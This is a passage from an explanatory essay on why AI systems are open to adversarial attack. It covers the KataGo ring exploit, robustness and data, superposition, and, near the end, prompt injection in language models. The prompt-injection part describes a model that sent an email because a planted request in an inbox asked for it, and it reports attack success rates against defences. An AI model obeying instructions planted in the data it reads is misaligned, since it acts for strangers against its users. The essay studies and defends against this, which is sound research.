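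Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the weakness behind the gift attack didn't come from ring training either. It had gone unnoticed because nobody had examined those positions.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers kept the share of adversarial training to a few tenths of a percent, partly because they care about ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues tried a much larger share. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and alternated between training it against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved network, for nine rounds. During each defensive phase, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

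With 256 visits, each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. It rarely reached 100%, which is surprising given how badly the adversary plays apart from its one trick.

Each version also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, so the network wasn't just forgetting one kind of ring as it learned the next. Such forgetting would have sent the training in circles, like the rock-paper-scissors player. Tseng and colleagues think it helped that each phase still trained on games from all the earlier ones.

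But the adversary trained against the ninth version beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training took about 26% as much computation as the victim's, including all earlier rounds.

Two more adversaries trained against only the final version, as an outside attacker would have to. They won 81% and 91% of games when the network had 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it had 4,096. So the nine rounds made the network harder to exploit when it searches deeply. They also made it weaker in ordinary play, by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, though it remained superhuman.

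### Too few examples, or too little learned from each

Nine rounds may be too few. Tseng and colleagues observe that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to train the defenses. A faster way to find varied attacks would allow many more rounds.

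The details of the attacks make this less convincing. All nine adversaries captured rings, and they differed mainly in the stones inside. One favored a small living group and another a very large one. Some used kos, positions where the players can capture back and forth at the same point, and the last used a small diamond. As Tseng and colleagues point out, a person who knows how to beat one of these adversaries would almost certainly beat them all, usually by capturing the inside group before losing the ring. The network, however, had to learn the variations more or less separately.

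KataGo also had many examples to learn from. It trained on about 1.26 billion more positions between the last network before ring training and the May 2024 version. If 0.08% to 0.3% of these came from games that started with rings, it trained on between 1 and 4 million such positions. Many would have come from later in the game, when the ring was no longer in danger, but a human player needs only a few games to understand the threat.

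Training covers too few of the states an adversary seeks, mainly because the network generalizes so little from each example. If KataGo learned to count each liberty once, training on a modest number of rings would be enough to cover all the others. But if it learns only to rate as risky the rings that look like those in training, developers have to cover every size, location and inner shape, and the adversary needs to find only one combination they missed.

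The training shows some signs of generalizing. When KataGo first trained on rings, the original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to collapse, while the later drop from 65% to 3% came faster. But the adversary from the ninth round also won 36% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. That version had an overlapping weakness even though it had trained on a different collection of ring positions. Such overlap would be less likely if each weakness were just left over from the particular positions someone had chosen.

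A direct test would be to leave one family of rings out of training, such as those with kos inside, while adding more and more examples of the others. If the network's errors on the missing family fell steadily, more coverage would be a realistic solution. If they barely changed, the problem would be generalization. Neither KataGo's ring training nor the nine rounds included this test.

Results on small boards give the coverage explanation a little more support. None of the adversaries won with its characteristic attack on boards smaller than 11 by 11. Wu regards Go on an 8-by-8 board as tentatively solved, because KataGo can list most of the best opening lines. Exploits should be hard to find where training can reach nearly every position that matters. However, a small board also has less room for a large ring, and the adversaries trained mostly on full-sized boards.

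### How much more data robustness can need

Image classifiers may also have too few training examples to be robust, even though they don't face an opponent who steers a game. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that a dataset can be more than large enough for ordinary accuracy but far too small for robustness.

In their simplest case there are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each input consists of $d$ noisy measurements:

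$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z.$$

Here $\theta$ is the typical input of the positive class, $z$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is its strength. A simple way to learn is to average the $n$ training examples after flipping the sign of the negative ones:

$$\hat w = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

The classifier then labels a new input by the sign of $\sum_j \hat w_j x_j$. As in Goh's formula, an attacker can move this sum by $\varepsilon\sum_j|\hat w_j|$ toward the wrong label.

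With few examples, $\hat w$ consists mostly of noise. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, because the errors in thousands of measurements largely cancel out. The attacker can prevent the cancellation by choosing the direction of every shift, so that each error in $\hat w$ counts against the classifier. For illustration, take $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=6$, every entry of $\theta$ equal to 1, and $\varepsilon=0.5$, a shift much smaller than the noise in any single measurement. The approximate results are:

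| Training examples | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | below 0.1% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 86% |
| 20 | above 99.9% | 99.9% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, which is 25 here. They also prove that no learning method can do much better, whatever kind of classifier it produces. A single example is enough for ordinary accuracy, however large $d$ is.

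Their experiments with real pictures follow a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced a network that resisted the attack on essentially every picture it had trained on, but on only 47% of new ones. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of new pictures correctly. The network could represent robust answers for the training pictures, but it failed to generalize that robustness to new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues later improved accuracy under attack by using large amounts of synthetic data, as one would expect if a shortage of data was part of the problem.

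How much data a network needs to be robust also depends on its design. Schmidt and colleagues study a second case, in which every measurement is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But if it first rounds each input to the nearer of the two values, small shifts have no effect and one example is enough. Pictures of handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white, and adding a rounding step to a network gave it close to the best robustness then known against moderate attacks on those pictures. A design that counted each liberty once might similarly reduce the number of examples a Go network needs to handle rings. The transformer experiment tested one alternative to convolution, but not a design built to count liberties this way.

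### What unlimited data would cure

Poor coverage and non-robust features are easy to confuse, because both allow a system to be accurate on average and fail under attack. They differ in what more data would do:

| Why the system fails | Unlimited ordinary data | Unlimited data that include the adversary's situations |
|---|---|---|
| It relies on a predictive but fragile feature | No cure | A cure, possibly at some cost in ordinary accuracy |
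| It has seen too few examples | A cure in the end | A cure |
| Ordinary play never tests the situation | No cure | A cure |
| It doesn't learn the general rule | No cure | A cure only for the cases included |

The artificial dataset that Tsipras and colleagues built belongs in the first row because more data from it would not remove the vulnerability. In the simple case that Schmidt and colleagues studied, more ordinary data does remove it, even without an attacker in training. The two datasets look much alike, so it isn't always obvious which problem a real dataset has.

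Both causes probably apply in vision. Non-robust features explain why image classifiers need adversarial training, and a lack of data may explain why it works less well than people hoped. Among the classifiers that Zimmerli and colleagues compared, training on more ordinary pictures made little difference once model size was held fixed, though that study didn't include a search for attacks. Adversarial training makes a large difference, as we would expect if ordinarily trained networks rely on non-robust features. The 47% result suggests that adversarially trained networks run short of examples.

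The third and fourth rows fit rings best. Additional ordinary self-play made the transformer program more vulnerable, and training KataGo on games that included the adversary's positions protected it mainly against similar positions. In 2025, researchers reported a similar pattern in language models, where defenses tuned to fixed sets of attacks mostly failed against attackers who adapted to the defenses.

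### Populations and equilibrium-seeking methods

If self-play causes the weakness, a different way of choosing opponents might help. One approach is to keep a population of strategies and repeatedly add new ones that exploit the current mixture. Another is to change the learning rule so that play settles toward an equilibrium instead of cycling. Tseng and colleagues consider both promising and suggest they might find the ring attack and train the network to resist it, but they didn't try either in Go.

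Their nine rounds were already close to a simple population method, since each version trained on games against all the adversaries so far. The disappointing result suggests that adding exploiters one at a time may be too slow in a game as large as Go. But all nine adversaries descended from the original ring attack, so a broader population might still do better, particularly if its members attacked in very different ways.

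Equilibrium-seeking methods have done best in games with hidden information. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights. A good player has to be unpredictable, so cycling is a serious problem. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes how DeepMind's program DeepNash deals with this by repeating three steps. DeepNash changes the game so that players are penalized for straying from a reference strategy, solves the changed game, and makes that solution the new reference. DeepMind (2022) describes the goal as a worst-case win rate of 50%, which an unexploitable player would achieve even against a perfect opponent.

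DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a public website. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that its opponents there were far from the best, didn't know they were playing a program, and had no reason to look for weaknesses they could use again. They add that at the 2023 world championship DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, with losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met. These games are too few to estimate exploitability, but one would hope for a better result from a program close to an equilibrium.

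Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program, for less than $8,000 in computation. It learns by self-play, with a penalty that keeps its moves fairly random early in training and weakens over time. Updates shrink along with the penalty, which damps cycling between strategies. When the developers weakened the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then became too predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

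Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, probably the best Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. The series tests robustness better than most matches between people and programs because Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks for the 20 games, and earned extra money for each win or draw. In a shorter variant of the game, he played 50 games against a version without search and then 50 against one with search. He lost 26 games and won 21 in the first series, then lost 31 and won 14 in the second, although by then he knew more about the program's style.

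But one person looking for weaknesses may miss those that an adversary trained to find them would exploit. Strong players faced superhuman Go programs for years before Wang and colleagues' adversary found the ring attack. Sokota and colleagues report no exploitability figure for Ataraxos and no adversary trained against it. Stratego is too large for exact exploitability calculations, but *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) provides them for four smaller, though still large, games. Its hypothesis is that simple self-play methods of the kind behind Ataraxos do as well as or better than more elaborate ones based on populations or fictitious play.

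Even if that is right for those games, it may not hold in games so large that training visits only a small fraction of their positions. An equilibrium-seeking rule can stop a program from cycling among strategies it has met, but it doesn't train the program to answer strategies that never come up. The randomness in Ataraxos's training should somewhat widen the range of positions it covers. Its developers still expected gaps, and they trained the network that guesses hidden pieces in a way meant to help with positions that only very different opponents, such as humans, would reach.

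One of their experiments also shows how easily a program can come to depend on an opponent like itself. Before each move, Ataraxos searches by playing out possible continuations, with its own network choosing the moves for both sides. A penalty normally keeps the chosen move close to what the network would have played without search. Search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218 with the penalty but lowered it to 1733 without it, because the search then found moves that exploited the program's own habits and failed against other opponents.

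Plain self-play has also done well in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on a public server and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The longer match gave one opponent 256 games to find a weakness. Still, these scores measure success against skilled people, and KataGo was exploitable despite an excellent record against such players.

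Training an adversary against Ataraxos would be a much better test, and it looks feasible. Ataraxos's code is public and the program is cheap to retrain, whereas DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works.

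## Shared neurons and high-dimensional geometry

Poor coverage explains why training never corrects a network on certain inputs, but not what goes wrong inside the network when it processes them. Geometric explanations address the second question. One is superposition, the interference between features that share neurons, and the others concern the inputs' high dimensionality.

### How overlapping features interfere

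A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow $h$. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction, a unit arrow $v_i$, and that $h$ is the sum of these arrows, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present, $a_i$. A later layer can read feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ points along $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

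The sum on the right is interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer of $n$ numbers has room for only $n$ such directions. If the layer stores more than $n$ features, some of their directions must overlap.

Suppose three features share two dimensions, with the second and third pointing 60 degrees to either side of the first. The first overlaps with each of the others by 0.5, and the others overlap with each other by −0.5. When only one feature is present, it always has the largest reading. For example, the second feature alone at strength 1 gives readings of 0.5, 1 and −0.5. But if the second and third are both present at strength 0.6 and the first is absent, the first feature's reading is $0.3+0.3=0.6$, while the other two readings are 0.3. The second and third features' vectors add up to exactly the vector that the first would produce alone at strength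 0.6, so no later layer can separate the two cases.

With more features, much smaller changes are enough. Suppose 80 neurons store 401 features, spread as evenly as possible, so that any two overlap by about 0.1. An attacker changes 400 of them by 0.05 each, choosing the signs so that every change pushes the last feature's reading in the same direction. That reading moves by $400\times 0.1\times 0.05 = 2$, twice the strength of a feature that is fully present. With random signs, the effects would mostly cancel, and the reading would typically move by only 0.1.

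Networks can tolerate overlap because an ordinary input contains few features, and because they can learn to subtract a small constant that hides the remaining interference. Neither protection is designed for an attacker who activates many features at once. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that some overlap is unavoidable in common designs. The image classifier ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096.

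### Experiments that vary the overlap

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then rebuild them. Such networks store more features in overlapping directions, known as superposition, when the features are rarer, so changing how often features appeared changed the amount of superposition. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to an attack that changed the input by 10% of its typical size. However, vulnerability dipped at the level of superposition where networks store features in pairs that point in opposite directions, then rose again.

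Adversarial training reduced superposition in these networks. In a pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average overlap of the robust one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of features seems to matter as well as their number.

Stevinson and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled test. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence in total, so they could recompute the right answer after any attack. The network had to pass this evidence through a bottleneck, a layer with fewer numbers than there were classes. To push an input from class $s$ to class $t$, their theory predicts that the best attack changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

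$$w_i\cdot(w_t-w_s),$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that the network uses for class $i$. An attack therefore changes evidence for classes that have nothing to do with $s$ or $t$, just because their directions overlap. The attacks that a search found matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0).

In experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded when the network had as many dimensions as classes. Adding classes without adding dimensions made the network steadily less robust. When they kept one class's direction at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

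The same setup may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When neighboring classes in a fixed circular order tended to appear together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

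These experiments intervene on the suspected cause, so they are good evidence that superposition can produce adversarial examples. But removing the bottleneck also let the network learn the exact rule for the right answer, and a network that follows it has no adversarial examples by definition. Nobody can give an image classifier the exact rule for recognizing a cat, so removing superposition might help it much less.

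### Evidence from real image classifiers

Nobody has found a way to remove superposition from a full-sized classifier without changing anything else. Gorton and Lewis instead compared copies of ResNet18 that others had adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders did better on the more robust copies, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but it seems plausible that a robust network ignores fine detail, which would leave less for the autoencoder to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

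They also found that a strong attack raised the number of active features in the last stage of the standard network from 126 to 351. We would expect this increase if the attack used many features at once, but altered pictures are unusual inputs and might activate extra features for other reasons.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted bottlenecks into vision transformers and tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the classes it didn't target. For example, one attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also pushed the network away from "horse" and toward "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a 2-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with 10 dimensions, as many as there are classes. In networks without a bottleneck, a stronger penalty on large parameters reduced the number of dimensions in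 use from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The correlations describe which classes an attack disturbs, not how easily it succeeds. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have hundreds of dimensions for ten classes, and small attacks still defeat them almost every time, so overlap between class directions is unlikely to be the main cause of their vulnerability. If superposition is responsible, most of the interference must happen in earlier layers, where researchers don't know in advance what the features are. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

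### Neurons with one job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) questioned whether networks pack unrelated concepts together at all. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Gorton and Lewis did their study. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. The figures depend on what counts as one job and which weak activations are ignored.

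Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, the image network behind the best-known early example of superposition. Researchers had been able to interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In a version with newer design elements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

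Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do.

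These findings are mostly not about interference, because a neuron can represent a single feature while the direction it writes to overlaps with other neurons' directions. In the example with three features in two dimensions, each feature could come from its own neuron, and the second and third would still combine to look like the first. In a language model, the neurons in each layer write their results into a much shorter list of numbers that the layers share. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token so that its loss, a measure of prediction error, rises by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That many contributions can't all have non-overlapping directions in a list of a few thousand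 numbers.

The findings weaken some of the evidence for the superposition account. If a network's neurons are already its features, a sparse autoencoder's error may be a poor measure of superposition, and the ResNet18 result depends on that measure. The reinterpretation of InceptionV1 also removes a prominent example of superposition in vision, the field where adversarial examples are best established.

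Cammarata's networks could be used to run the missing experiment. The original and improved versions of InceptionV1 have the same size and training data but differ greatly in how mixed their neurons appear. If small image changes fool both equally easily, mixed neurons are not what makes image networks fragile. That result wouldn't rule out overlapping directions, which would have to be measured separately.

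A second test could build on *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in which setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in a large language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. An attack that adds up many slight disturbances should depend on weak activations far more than the model's processing of ordinary text does. If removing them made such attacks much harder, that would be strong evidence for interference. If the attacks still worked, the superposition account would have to explain how a few strong activations cause the failure.

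### From linearity to smoothness

An older theory makes no assumption about features. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the output. The weak clues in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial dataset added up in the same way.

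Real networks are only piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces. The network also bent more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This is strong evidence against the exact version of the theory. A looser version could still be true, because a function can bend many times without changing its overall slope much.

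Bubeck and Sellke asked how smooth a network of a given size can be. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A small constant limits the damage from a tiny perturbation. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), they considered a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy training examples of $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. Leaving out constant factors, they proved that

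$$\text{Lipschitz constant}\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Fitting $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. For a network with $p = 10$ million parameters, the bound is $\sqrt{nd/p} \approx 3.9$. Reducing it to 1 would take about 154 million parameters, and each further halving would take four times as many.

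The law assumes isoperimetry, which roughly means that the data spread out through all $d$ dimensions, as random noise does. Photographs vary much less freely. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and gets a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, which is only 0.07 for the same network, too small to be a real obstacle. A real dataset could therefore require far fewer than 154 million parameters.

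Even where the law applies, it means only that small networks can't be smooth and doesn't guarantee that large ones will be. This is consistent with results in vision, where larger networks benefit more from adversarial training but ordinary training doesn't make them robust. So the law may help explain why size is useful, but it doesn't explain why large networks remain exploitable.

### Exponential misalignment

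Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, proposed in March 2026 that networks are fragile because they accept far too many inputs as examples of each class. They call the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to class $c$ its perceptual manifold:

$$\{x : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

To sample from the set, they start with random noise and adjust it until the network is more than 90% confident. They then measure how many dimensions the samples vary in. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\ldots$ are the variances of the samples along independent axes, the participation ratio is

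$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one axis and reaches the full number of dimensions if the variation is equal along all of them.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. On ImageNet, it was above 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues describe the mismatch between network and human categories as exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. If the network's "cat" set fills almost the whole space of images, every picture of a dog is close to some point in that set.

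A simplified model shows how strongly distance can depend on dimension. For a random image in $D$ dimensions and an ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of them, the expected squared distance is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With $D=3{,}072$, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in all of them. This isn't quite close enough, since the usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes each value by at most 8 levels out of 255, a squared distance of at most about 3. The sets that real networks accept would have to be closer than the ellipsoids in the model.

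They often are in the networks that Salvatore and colleagues measured. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, and those sets lay further from a random image, as the theory predicts. The squared distance ranged from about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions to almost zero for those with the most. Even the most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. Most samples looked like noise to people, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer.

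The sampling method links the two predictions. It starts from noise, which varies in every dimension, and stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so its samples are still almost pure noise and their participation ratio must be high. High dimension may then be a result of the short distance rather than its cause. This interpretation fits one of the paper's controls, in which CLIP's set for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

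The 18 networks also show only a correlation, because nobody had trained them to reduce the dimension of these sets. Training networks to do that directly, without showing them attacks, would test whether reducing the dimension makes them robust. If it did, the theory would have identified something developers could act on. If only adversarial training both reduced the dimension and made networks robust, the dimension would be more useful for measuring fragility than for explaining it.

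### Text and Go

Salvatore and colleagues conjecture that language models have the same problem, and that for any next word, an enormous number of gibberish strings would probably make a model produce it confidently. This is consistent with the strings that Howe and colleagues found by search and appended to emails and film reviews. Superposition is also consistent with those strings, since a search over tokens could find a combination that activates many overlapping features.

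The superposition account also implies that a network should lose some capacity as it becomes more robust, because it has to store fewer features or arrange them less efficiently. Howe and colleagues' models usually lost no accuracy in adversarial training. This counts slightly against the account, although models that classify spam may have plenty of spare capacity.

Prompt injection fits these explanations less well. The model interprets the planted sentence correctly but wrongly obeys it, and neither overlapping features nor a huge set of gibberish inputs that the model accepts is needed to explain that error.

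The ring attack on KataGo fits worst. Stevinson and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input within a small distance of an ordinary one. The ring attack takes more than a hundred turns of legal moves, which lead far from any position that KataGo normally encounters. The adversary can't choose the nearest misjudged position, as an attacker of an image classifier can, because KataGo places half the stones. Smoothness isn't even desirable in Go, since one stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies, and a network that changed its evaluation only slightly after every move would play badly.

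Wang and colleagues' matched positions differ by only one or two stones, so they are closer to the vision setting, and interference could in principle be involved. But KataGo examines thousands of continuations before a move, and each of them changes the board. An error that depended on a precise combination of many slight effects should disappear in most of those continuations, whereas KataGo's misjudgment persists as long as the ring stays closed. People can also carry out the attack by hand, which suggests that the error doesn't depend on such a precise combination.

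Exponential misalignment can be extended loosely to Go, but it then becomes the coverage explanation. KataGo probably rates a vast number of strange positions as safely won when they are lost, and self-play visits almost none of them. This account no longer depends on distance or dimension.

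## Instructions and data in one stream: the cause peculiar to language models

Security researchers explain that a language model follows instructions planted in its input because it receives instructions and data in the same form, and nothing in its design separates them. This explanation is more direct than the geometric one.

### One sequence of tokens

When a user asks an assistant to summarize an email, the surrounding software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into one sequence of tokens. The model looks up each token's embedding (a list of numbers that represents it) in the same table, so the word "send" gets the same embedding whether it came from the user's request or the email. The model then passes all the embeddings through the same layers.

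Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write out what happens next. At the position where the model works out its next action, attention collects

$$\sum_{j\in T} a_j v_j \;+\; \sum_{j\in U} a_j v_j,$$

where $T$ is the set of trusted positions, $U$ is the set of untrusted ones, $v_j$ is the information at position $j$ and $a_j$ is the weight it gets. Only these weights, which depend on training, limit how far a stranger's text affects the action.

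Developers mark the start of each part with special tokens that outsiders normally can't type. But *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) points out that these tokens show only where one turn ends and the next begins, and that everything inside a turn is ordinary text. If a user pastes a document into their own message without saying so, the model receives the same input as if the user had written every word, so no amount of training can teach it to treat the two cases differently.

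Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) give an example with no attacker in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* They told the language model Phi-3-medium that it was an email client, that it could send emails when the user asked, and that it must never act on requests found in emails. Then they asked it to summarize the user's inbox. In one message, a colleague named Daniel asked for a team-building idea and a reply with the subject "Confirm". The model called the function that sends email. It treated Daniel's request as an instruction from the user, which would have been correct if the user had typed it.

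A Go program can't mistake data for instructions. Its goal of winning comes from its training and its search code, and no arrangement of stones is an instruction to resign. An image classifier's task is also fixed, so an attacker who alters the pixels can change only its output.

### Measuring separation

To measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart, Zverev and colleagues add a short request $x$ to one or the other. Let $g(s,d)$ be the model's distribution of replies to instructions $s$ and data $d$. The separation score is

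$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\big[\,D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)\,\big],$$

where $D$ measures how much two distributions differ and $+$ joins two texts. A model that simply ran its instructions and data together would receive $s+x+d$ both times and score 0.

Nobody can compute this exactly, so Zverev and colleagues wrote questions with one-word answers that are unlikely to appear otherwise. In one of their 9,160 test items, the model has to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch that ends with a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the reply, the model answered the question instead of treating it as part of the paragraph. The practical score is the share of questions the model doesn't answer when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when they are in its instructions. If a model answers 80 questions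 as instructions and 60 of those 80 as data, it scores 20/80, or 25%.

The nine models tested scored between 13% and 73%. Larger models did no better. GPT-4 scored 21% and GPT-3.5 scored 57%, perhaps because a more capable model can more easily do both tasks at once. The test was somewhat unfair, since it put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. Prompts that specified which part was data raised GPT-4's score to 95%, though GPT-4 had also helped write the test items. The same approach raised the average for the seven open models only from 38% to 53%. Fine-tuning raised that average to 96%, but the fine-tuned models answered only 50% of the questions that were actual instructions, down from 68%.

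The weakness persists in newer models of similar size. Penman measured 24.3% for Qwen3.5-9B, after correcting a flaw in the scoring. Answering a stray question about crows is hardly a security failure, and some users would welcome it, but the low scores mean that a request's place in the input often has little effect on whether the model follows it.

### What models learn in place of a boundary

Models don't obey every sentence they read, so they must be using something to tell their users' text from the text of documents. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal states and found that these track who a text sounds like more closely than the author indicated by the markers. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) reports that models trained specifically to tell trusted from untrusted text relied on two other shortcuts, the type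 of task and how close a passage was to the start of the input.

These shortcuts resemble KataGo's presumed way of counting liberties. Style and position identify the source of a text correctly in nearly every ordinary conversation, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn anything better. But an attacker can choose the style. The missing boundary between instructions and data is peculiar to language models, but the substitute they learn for it fails in the same way as learned rules in other domains.

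### Building the mark into the network

If the lack of a boundary between instructions and data is the cause, adding one should help. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives every token two possible embeddings. Instruction tokens keep the usual embedding, while for data tokens the network splits it into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(p,q)$ becomes $(-q,p)$.

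The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, and the rotation adds no parameters. An email client labels the user's request as instructions and every email as data before the model sees either, so nothing a sender writes in an email can stop its embeddings from being rotated.

The team then fine-tuned several models on about 52,000 ordinary examples that contained no attacks. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for the same models fine-tuned with text markers, mostly without loss of usefulness. Averaged across models, the success rate of injections hidden in ordinary text fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. When the team gave the planted text ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, the model followed it almost twice as often. This is strong evidence that the missing mark is one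 cause, because the intervention changed only the mark.

But the shared stream isn't the only cause. In one ASIDE model, a simple classifier could perfectly separate instructions and data from the first layer onward, yet attacks still sometimes succeeded, so the network had the information but didn't always use it.

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) intervene on the attention weights instead. Each attention head learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each kind of text, which multiplies the head's attention to that text. Suppose a head attends equally to the user's request and a planted instruction, with a gate of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the instruction. The request then gets $1/1.1$, or 91%, of the head's attention to the two. Other heads can still attend to the untrusted text, so the model can still summarize it.

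For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, this takes only 18,432 trained numbers. The tests used attackers that had learned by trial and error, some against the defended model itself. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the original model, 85% against a version fine-tuned to resist injection, and 10% against the gated one. An attacker with full access to the gated model still reached 50%, but needed about three times as much computation as against the original.

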